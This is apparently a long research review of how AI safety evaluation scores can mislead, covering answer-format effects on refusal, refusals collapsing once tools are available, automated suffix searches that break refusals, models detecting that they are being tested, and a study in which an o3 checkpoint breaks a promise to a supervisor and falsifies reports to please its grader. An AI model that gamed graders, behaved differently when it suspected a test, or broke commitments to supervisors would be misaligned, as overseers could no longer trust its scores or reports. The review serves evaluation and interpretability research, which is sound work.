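WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put these questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in two forms. One form kept the four options and told the model to reply with only a letter. The other removed the options, so the model had to answer in its own words.

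Llama refused to answer the open-ended questions about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%, but Llama refused some questions in most of its ten attempts. When the models had to answer the same questions with a letter, both almost always did. They were right about as often on the questions they tended to refuse as on the others, so a correct letter is a poor predictor of whether a model would refuse the question in conversation.

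The instruction to give a letter seems to matter more than the options do. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly when asked for a letter. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as 99.5% of its open-ended refusals did, but only 1.7% of its other open-ended replies. With the question and options alone, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05. Describing the question as multiple choice, without that instruction, left it between 0.34 and 0.52.

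Llama's internal activity also differed between the two forms. On open-ended questions, the refusal signal built up gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. At layer 11, activations on the multiple-choice versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.035 with the refusal direction, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts and below the 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended versions of the same questions.

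Epifantsev and colleagues concluded that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. To test this, they ablated the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters:

| Heads removed | Probability of the correct letter | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.008 |
| Ten that promote answer letters | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | Close to 0.77 | Close to 0.008 |

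The probability of "I" rose about sixfold, but the correct letter was still 13 times as likely. The rise recovered only about a tenth of the refusal signal Llama showed without the letter instruction. In Qwen, the ablation affected the letters much less, and the refusal signal stayed near zero.

Even the small rise in Llama may occur only because probabilities must add up to 1. When the letters lose probability, other words must gain it, and "I" was an obvious next candidate. Removing random heads doesn't control for this, because it barely lowered the letters' probability. The ablated heads also can't be what weakened the refusal reading, because they are in layers 24 to 31 and the reading was already weak at layer 11. Later layers can't affect earlier ones within a single run. The model may instead be following the instruction to answer with a letter, which rules out "I can't help with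 that".

Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal signal on open-ended questions and left the letter choices almost unchanged. This single dissociation supports treating WMDP scores as separate from refusal. The head ablation impaired the letter answers without reducing refusal, which would complete a double dissociation if the ablation damaged Llama's knowledge. But it may have damaged only Llama's ability to write a letter. A researcher could check this by removing the same heads and asking the questions in open-ended form.

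A test of dangerous knowledge works better if the model doesn't refuse, so WMDP benefits from a format that prevents refusals. But its score isn't evidence about whether the model would refuse to share what it knows. The format matters more for multiple-choice tests that claim to measure safe behaviour. Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items moved safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points.

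### Talking and acting

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* examines a second change of setting, from conversation to tool use. The researchers gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, first as ordinary conversation and then with the tools needed to carry them out. In an intermediate condition, the model could see the tools but was told to reply in prose. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

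| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, reply in prose | Instruction to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

These models' refusal rates are within eight points of one another in conversation, but range from under 10% to 78% with tools. Much of the drop in refusals came as soon as the tools were visible. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools had little effect.

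The models still seemed to recognize harm when they had tools. A harm direction taken from conversations ranked a harmful tool request above a harmless one 76 to 91% of the time. But with tools, the models needed a stronger harm reading before they refused. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates at similar readings were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

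A higher threshold changes how strict a model is, which doesn't by itself require a different mechanism. The high conversational scores also didn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones very well, since the models refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests in conversation, by the same definition of refusal. Some of the refusals that disappeared with tools may therefore have had little to do with recognising harm.

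To test whether the two settings rely on different parts of the model, the researchers selected neurons that contributed more to the harm reading in one setting than in the other, then ablated each set in both settings. With tools, ablating the "tool" neurons lowered the harm reading more than ablating the "conversation" neurons did. In conversation, ablating the "conversation" neurons lowered it more. Both results held in all seven dense models (those that use all their weights for every word) whenever the sets contained at least 800 neurons. The selected neurons also had larger effects than random neurons matched for layer and overall contribution.

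The results cross over as a double dissociation should, but they concern the strength of an internal reading. The researchers did not test whether removing the neurons changed refusals. The way they chose the neurons also made a crossover likely, although they measured it on requests they had not used for that choice. The safest interpretation is that the two settings use many of the same neurons to different degrees, much as both sets of connections in Plaut's reading network contributed to concrete and abstract words, but unequally.

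The results for attention heads were less consistent. In 8 of 28 comparisons, removing the heads selected for the other setting had the larger effect. The pattern also did not hold in gpt-oss-20b, the only model that was not dense.

In most of the models, refusals were easier to break when the model had tools than in conversation. The researchers ran an automated search for text that, when added to a request, would make the model comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke every tool refusal in Llama 3.1 70B and none of the conversational refusals. In Ministral 3 8B, it broke 100% of tool refusals and 92% of conversational ones. These figures come from only 8 to 12 requests per model, and the search had different targets in the two settings, a tool call with tools and the words "Sure, here is" in conversation. Still, a refusal score from conversation is evidence only about that setting, so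 developers who deploy a model as an agent need a separate score for agentic use.

### Knowing that it is a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a rival explanation for every safety score, since a model could refuse, tell the truth or add a warning because it recognises a test and responds as testers would want. Adding harmless prompts doesn't solve the problem, because such a model would answer those helpfully. Testers can make their prompts more realistic, but the prompts are still part of a test, and the model could still recognise that. In principle, an intervention could stop the model from recognising the test without changing the prompts.

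How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked about an interaction afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

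In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried to change test awareness directly in three open models with about 32 billion parameters. They trained a probe to distinguish passages of reasoning about whether the user was testing the model from passages about the task itself. They then edited the model's weights to push its activations along the probe's direction or against it. On HarmBench, the share of QwQ's replies that showed test awareness rose from 22.9% to 54.7% with one edit and fell to zero with the other.

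The edits did not significantly change how often a language-model judge rated the models as carrying out HarmBench's harmful requests. Abdelnabi and Salem suspected that the judge was missing partial compliance, so they wrote 150 requests, such as forging a university transcript, that a model could carry out with a single tool call. The table shows how often each model did so when the request named a real institution.

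| Model | Unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when it was less aware of being tested, which suggests that tests make it look safer than it is. The other two models became more harmful when they were more aware, so tests may make them look less safe than they are. If these effects are real, subtracting the same amount from every model's safety score would not correct for awareness.

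There are two reasons to doubt that awareness itself was responsible. First, any sufficiently large edit might weaken a model's refusals. Qwen3 complied more after both edits, although only slightly more after the one that raised awareness, and Abdelnabi and Salem compared the edited models only with the originals, not with models edited along a random direction. Second, the edits also changed how often the models treated a scenario as hypothetical. The edit towards awareness raised this from 28.1% to 58.9% of QwQ's HarmBench replies. The unedited QwQ carried out 69.7% of the tasks that named an obviously made-up institution, compared with 36.2% of those that named a real one. The edited QwQ may therefore have complied more because it thought nobody would get hurt, whether or not it thought it was taking a test.

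*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern in Nemotron 49B. Suppressing awareness left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while raising awareness cut it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The unchanged score is some evidence that awareness had not distorted the original result, but words suggesting awareness appeared at a rate of only 0.8% before the intervention, so there may have been little to suppress. The drop shows that the model could get a better score if it suspected a test more often. As with patching, intervening in only one direction would have missed one of these results.

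### Is the direction really awareness?

These experiments all depend on finding the right direction, and a direction that changes evaluation awareness may also change other behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Training models to be more sycophantic also raised it. Recognising tests may therefore be part of a broader sensitivity to what people want. If so, suppressing evaluation awareness could lower a safety score by making the model less sycophantic, even if the model had not recognised the test.

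Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built an awareness direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best layer in each of six open models, the direction separated MASK prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But it barely predicted which MASK prompts would lead a model to say it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four models the best random direction did better.

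Adding the same direction during generation did make some models talk about tests. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating for this talk rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B but only 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The team did not measure whether the models' answers became safer or more honest. In open models more generally, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and responding to steering were only weakly related, though it examined changes in behaviour closely in only one model.

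Detectors of unspoken test awareness are hard to judge because nobody knows which prompts a model has recognised as tests without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get around this by training Qwen3.5 27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. They then tested ten probes, 22 readings that translate activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear, although one of the directions was effective for steering.

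The sign's rate also varied widely between benchmarks. When the prompt reminded the model which family it belonged to, the sign appeared on 99.7% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions but only 5.0% of HarmBench prompts and 2.6% of StrongREJECT prompts. It appeared on 14.8% of messages from real users. If the sign is accurate, multiple-choice questions would be much easier for this model to recognise as tests than requests for harmful help. It rarely recognised the harmful requests as tests, so awareness can't explain most of its refusals of them. But the researchers had chosen training examples from evaluations in which the sign already appeared, which may have taught the model to mark only the most exam-like prompts. When the researchers stated in the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%.

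Donnelly and colleagues also describe a clearer success by Tim Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to write type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering the model towards ordinary use reduced this behaviour. Hua and colleagues knew that awareness of being evaluated caused the behaviour because they had trained the connection themselves. A refusal can have other causes, and steering that removed it could have acted on any of them.

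A related kind of awareness is the recognition that a grader will score the output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. Steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned, so some of its success in training seems to have depended on attention to the grader.

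### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intended will behave in the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They did not ablate or steer anything. Their method has three steps:

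1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals according to which the grader rewards one choice and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their choices.

The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers needed two opposing parties because an earlier attempt, in which their documents gave only one party's preference, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it followed the EU's supposed rules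 on coding style.

The measure compares how often the two copies make some choice f, such as using double quotation marks in code:

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

R is the rate of choosing f, and logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). The logit scale keeps differences near 0% and 100% from looking too small. A positive gap means the model's choices agree with the grader.

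The team first tried the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training and a bias in the original model.

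They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. So later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to whatever was in the documents.

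The experiment most relevant to safety scores was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
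| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that put the leadership first would have broken its promise more often in the right-hand column. The late checkpoint broke its promise less often there, with a gap of about 4.2 on the logit scale, compared with 0.7 for the early one. The same contrast between the checkpoints appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

An honesty evaluation based on this scenario would have scored one copy of the late checkpoint at 91% and the other at 13%, although the copies differed only in the documents they had trained on. By the causal account of validity, much of the evaluation's score would reflect beliefs about the grader. This is stronger evidence for a rival mechanism than the steering experiments, because the researchers specified in advance which way each copy's score should move. They also avoided off-distribution activations, since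 each copy computed its activations in the normal way.

Training on about 20 million tokens of documents can change a model in unintended ways, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks. Both sets of documents discussed honesty and broken commitments at length, which probably explains why the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after training on them, under either belief. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before this training, so nearly all of the change came from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. The results come from a single training run without safety training, so they may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

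Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained two models to cheat on programming tests, and these models provide a partly independent check. Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader shifted the models' choice between two ways of writing a list. Training to cheat increased the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which according to Redwood had absorbed the training less strongly.

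The researchers suggest using the same approach for other traits that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure. A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because models that could state the planted facts when asked did not always recall them during a task. A more capable model might also realise that someone had planted them.

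## Can a behaviour survive the removal of its mechanism?

A behaviour can survive the removal of the mechanism that produced it. Removing one part of a model changes the input to later parts, and their response may preserve the behaviour, an effect called self-repair. Suppose a researcher removes what seems to be a model's recognition of harm, and its refusal rate falls only from 95% to 94%. Because of self-repair, the intact model may still have relied on recognising harm to refuse, so the researcher could be wrong to dismiss that mechanism.

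### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". The paper measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. A lead of 1 logit makes one word about 2.7 times as likely as the other. On average, the right name led by 3.56 logits.

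Three attention heads, which the team called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. They seemed to account for most of this lead, but it shrank by only 5% when the team replaced all three heads' outputs with averages. Other heads now had more direct influence on the answer, and the team named the top eight backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation.

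Anyone who saw only the ablation result would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The team removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with what the same layer had produced on other prompts.

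They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is removed and the rest of the model responds. The total effect should be at least as large, since removing a layer ought to disrupt later ones too, but it was smaller for most layers. In the middle of the model, where self-repair was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

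Later layers compensated for a removed layer in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual, which the team compared to the Hydra growing new heads. In other cases, later MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. When the team removed layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation was of the second kind.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and measured the effect on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit but removing it lowers that word's logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3 through self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was partial, and the amount varied greatly from word to word even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

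Some of the repair came from rescaling rather than from another head or neuron. Just before predicting a word, a model rescales its activation to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other heads' contributions to the right word. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

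They were not too worried about how self-repair would affect the search for important parts. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so those parts usually still stand out after self-repair has hidden some of their effect, except when the repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

### Ablation as a dose

Suppose one part of a model adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later part that takes its output as input subtracts 0.7. Removing the first part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. It looks as if the rest of the model made up for the other 0.7, but no other part has taken over the first part's function.

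Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Rather than simply deleting the core, they set it to a series of values:

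a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on a statement and on its partner, Δ is the partner's activations minus the statement's, and λ is the dose. At a dose of 1, the core has its normal value. At 0, it carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given. At −1, it has the partner's value, so its signal is reversed.

In an invented example, a core neuron has an activation of 6 on "Chicago is in the United States" and 2 on "Chicago is in Canada". The midpoint is 4, and Δ is −4 for the true statement. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which is a dose of −2 because 4 − (−2/2)(−4) = 0. This goes well beyond removing the signal and makes the true statement look even more false than the false one normally does. For the false statement, Δ is +4, so the same ablation is a dose of +2 and strengthens the original signal.

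Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. If the neuron's average over all statements is 4, the Chicago pair gets a dose of 0. But if a true statement has an activation of 5 and its partner 4.5, the same replacement gives the true statement a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation would give to two of GPT-2 small's name movers. The doses fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the sentence pairs in one head and 8% in the other.

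The team then measured how much each later part contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution followed an approximately straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope of that contribution with respect to the core's signal. A part with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger. A part with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. The table uses own = −0.3 and γ = −0.7, which are close to the fitted values for one neuron in Gemma 2 9B on true statements.

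| Dose | The core's signal | The neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −0.3 − 0.7 = −1.0 |
| 0.5 | Halved | −0.3 − 0.35 = −0.65 |
| 0 | Absent | −0.3 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 |

Removing the core's signal raises this neuron's contribution from −1.0 to −0.3. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the neuron was already opposing the core, and the ablation weakened that opposition, though a researcher might interpret the rise as compensation for the lost signal. An emergency backup would instead stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough, and then switch on.

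Of the 81 later neurons and other directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual rather than sudden, but slightly curved lines fitted better, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The team had chosen the candidates because their outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other parts.

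The same test on GPT-2 small covered ten later heads. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers.

### Removing parts together

A researcher who suspects a backup can remove it along with the part that it might replace. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a search method:

1. Remove each candidate on its own and measure how much the model's output changes.
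2. Remove the main parts, such as the name movers.
3. With those still missing, remove each candidate again and measure the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew.

If removing a head changes the output by 0.02 in the intact model and by 0.40 once the name movers have been removed, the head's score is the difference, 0.38. A head whose removal has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

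On the test sentences, removing GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other trios of heads that did similar damage lowered the AUROC to 0.40. The method was therefore detecting backups for the name movers in particular, not just heads that respond to any damage.

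The team also removed the name movers while holding the method's top eight heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond. The lead fell by a further 0.90 logits. Outside this well-studied case, the method's rankings agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

These results fit the counterweight account better than the word "backup" suggests. Together, the eight known backups added 0.57 logits to the right name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. A head that always helps, and helps more when the core's signal is weak, has a negative slope, so Ahmad and colleagues would class it as a counterweight, although most people would call it a backup. The model's connections were also fixed throughout, so any response to the ablation had to come from something the network could already do.

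It still matters whether a part stopped opposing the answer or started supporting it more, because only added support gives the model another source for the behaviour. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these two effects in six Pythia models on the same kind of name task. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and measured how far that name's lead fell. They repeated this while holding the backup heads at their original outputs, and again while also holding the heads that normally suppress the name. The table gives the results in logits for the smallest and largest models.

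| Model | Direct contribution removed | Actual fall | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small model did slightly better after losing the heads, mainly because the suppressors opposed the answer less. In the large model, the backups mattered more than the suppressors, so weaker suppression can't explain all of the self-repair. The large model also repaired much less of the damage, so self-repair may be a smaller problem in large models. But this is one simple task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. Even at that size, performance fell by about a third less than the heads' direct contribution.

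### Refusals in audio models

Refusal also seems to have redundant mechanisms. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), two methods of choosing neurons produced sets that overlapped by only 3 to 6%, yet researchers could use either set to make a model refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to create such redundancy deliberately. The developers find a direction that controls refusal, remove it, train the model to refuse without it, and repeat. Each resulting direction can trigger a refusal on its own. If a researcher ablated only one, the model would still refuse and the direction would look irrelevant.

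*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) gives an example of how a null result could mislead a safety researcher. Foo and Lee studied models that answer spoken requests, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, whose language model has 28 layers. They used 588 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, read aloud by a synthetic voice. For each request, they calculated a refusal margin, which is how strongly the model favours opening words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure". They then found the direction in each layer that separated harmful from harmless requests.

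Harm was almost perfectly readable in every layer they tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Removing the direction from harmful requests had very different effects in different layers:

| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layers 8 to 15 together | −6.01 |

The average margin was 6.85 before ablation, so the ablation at layer 16 was enough to eliminate it. The ablation at layer 8 had about a seventieth of that effect. Someone who tested only layer 8 might have concluded that the model detects harm but doesn't use this information to refuse. But removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together had 85% of the effect of the ablation at layer 16.

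One explanation is self-repair, in which later layers restore what the model lost at layer 8. But Foo and Lee point out that the joint ablation included layer 15, which has a large effect of its own, and that layer 14 alone accounted for −2.51. Ablating only layers 8 to 13 together would have been a better test. Alternatively, the model may never have used the direction at layer 8, and later layers may have detected the harm from other information in the activations.

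Some of the readable difference between the harmful and harmless requests may reflect wording rather than harm, because the harmful requests were natural commands and the harmless ones followed templates. With naturally worded harmless questions from XSTest, the effect shrank to −1.79 at layer 16 and −0.03 at layer 8, but the large gap between the layers remained.

The study also shows how a behaviour can survive without any repair. In four models, ablation at a single middle or late layer lowered the refusal margin by between 5.6 and 7.7. It turned 75% of Qwen's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, 13.1 and 8.2, so they may still have favoured refusal after the drop. Foo and Lee measured the margins and the answers in separate runs, so they can't confirm this. But a count of harmful answers alone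 would have suggested that the direction had no effect in DeSTA2.5.

### Recovery and distant effects in the brain

Neurologists have long known that intact parts of the brain can take on the functions of damaged ones, a process called vicariation. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation to Enhance Upper Limb Motor Practice Poststroke* describes an experiment on healthy people that closely resembles co-ablation. Researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress the left dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in controlling movement, and people's right-hand performance didn't change. Scans showed that the left area was less active and the matching area on the right was more active. Performance got worse only when the researchers disrupted the right area as well.

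Brain damage can also make the injured region look more important than it is, which is the opposite of vicariation's effect. In diaschisis, which Constantin von Monakow described in the early twentieth century, an injury reduces activity in distant, undamaged regions connected to the injured one (*Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*). A patient may then lose an ability that the injured region never provided.

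Von Monakow believed that after milder injuries, function returns passively as diaschisis wears off, according to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*. A neuropsychologist can therefore learn something by testing a patient again months later. Waiting doesn't help with a language model, because if an ablation makes a later layer malfunction by giving it unusual input, the layer will malfunction in the same way on every run. But a researcher can hold that layer at its original output and see whether the malfunction caused the change in behaviour.

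### What an unchanged score allows

If a model's refusal score stays the same after an ablation, the model can get that score on those prompts without the removed part, provided that the rest of the model is free to respond to the ablation. The intact model may still have used that part. For example, it might normally refuse because it recognises harm, and refuse in reaction to alarming words only when that recognition fails.

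A separate test of recognition makes the result much more informative. If the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the ablation did not remove recognition, perhaps because it missed its target or because other parts of the model restored the ability. The unchanged refusal score is then no evidence about whether refusals depend on recognition. But if recognition has fallen to chance and the model still refuses the right requests, a general backup for recognition can't be the reason, since it would also have restored performance on the recognition test.

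This second result would count against the evaluation even if recognition produces the refusals in the intact model. The model can no longer recognise harm but its score hasn't changed, so a model that never had the ability might score just as well. On the causal account of validity, the researcher would be right to doubt that the score measures recognition, though the result wouldn't rule out recognition as the usual mechanism.

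If a score only counts refusals, an unchanged score is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the removed part, because the model may favour refusing much less and still give the same answers. Measuring the refusal margin, which is how strongly the model favours refusing over complying, would reveal that change. Holding later parts at their original outputs, or removing likely backups as well, can reveal an effect hidden by self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the missing one. If the margin still doesn't move, the case that the model doesn't use the part on those prompts is much stronger. If the margin falls after a joint removal, the researcher also has to show that removing the same number of unrelated parts lowers it less, since any behaviour will fail once enough of the model is missing.

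## Can an intervention change a behaviour for the wrong reason?

Self-repair can hide the importance of a part that a model relies on. An ablation or patch may also mislead in the opposite way, by changing a behaviour as a researcher predicted even though the model doesn't normally produce the behaviour in the way the researcher supposes. For instance, if deleting a supposed harm detector stopped a model's refusals, the code might have deleted something else, or the deletion might have disturbed a later part that has nothing to do with recognising harm.

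### Code that removed the wrong thing

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the simplest version of this mistake while auditing existing code for ablating attention heads. In GPT-2, each head in a layer produces its own output, and a matrix then mixes these outputs before they join the residual stream. The code set some numbers to zero after the mixing, when they no longer belonged to any one head.

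Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 3 and 1, and the matrix computes their sum and difference, giving (4, 2). Removing the first head means replacing the 3 with 0, which gives (1, −1). The faulty code would instead zero the first number after mixing, giving (0, 2), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang ran the faulty and corrected code on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated list, such as "lamp river coat glass. lamp river coat", with the right word. The two versions' estimates of how much each head mattered were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code still produced a ranking, and nothing indicated that it was wrong.

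With the corrected code, Huang found heads with a real effect. He chose the top five on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the right word's log probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts a typical probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

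It is less clear that these heads do anything specific to copying. Huang also tested them on addition problems, which GPT-2 small always got wrong. Because its accuracy was already 0%, a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that every ablation spared addition. But removing the heads must have lowered the log probability for addition by about 0.27, since it hurt copying by only 0.139 more than it hurt addition. About 1 in 13 random sets of heads showed a gap of at least 0.139 (p = 0.078). In a bigger run the gap shrank to 0.056, and more than a quarter of random sets matched or exceeded it (p = 0.274). The heads chosen in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, did pass this comparison with random sets (p = 0.001). Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where damage could plausibly affect almost any task.

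### A patch through an unused path

An intervention can mislead even when its code is correct. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The network multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results, so its output is always x. Only the third hidden number carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output because it is multiplied by 0. Makelov and colleagues call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

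Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from a run on the input 5. A successful patch should make the output 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction that mixes the first and second equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

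The last patch works although neither of its ingredients does. Patching along a direction v of length 1 uses the formula

h' = h + (s·v − h·v)v

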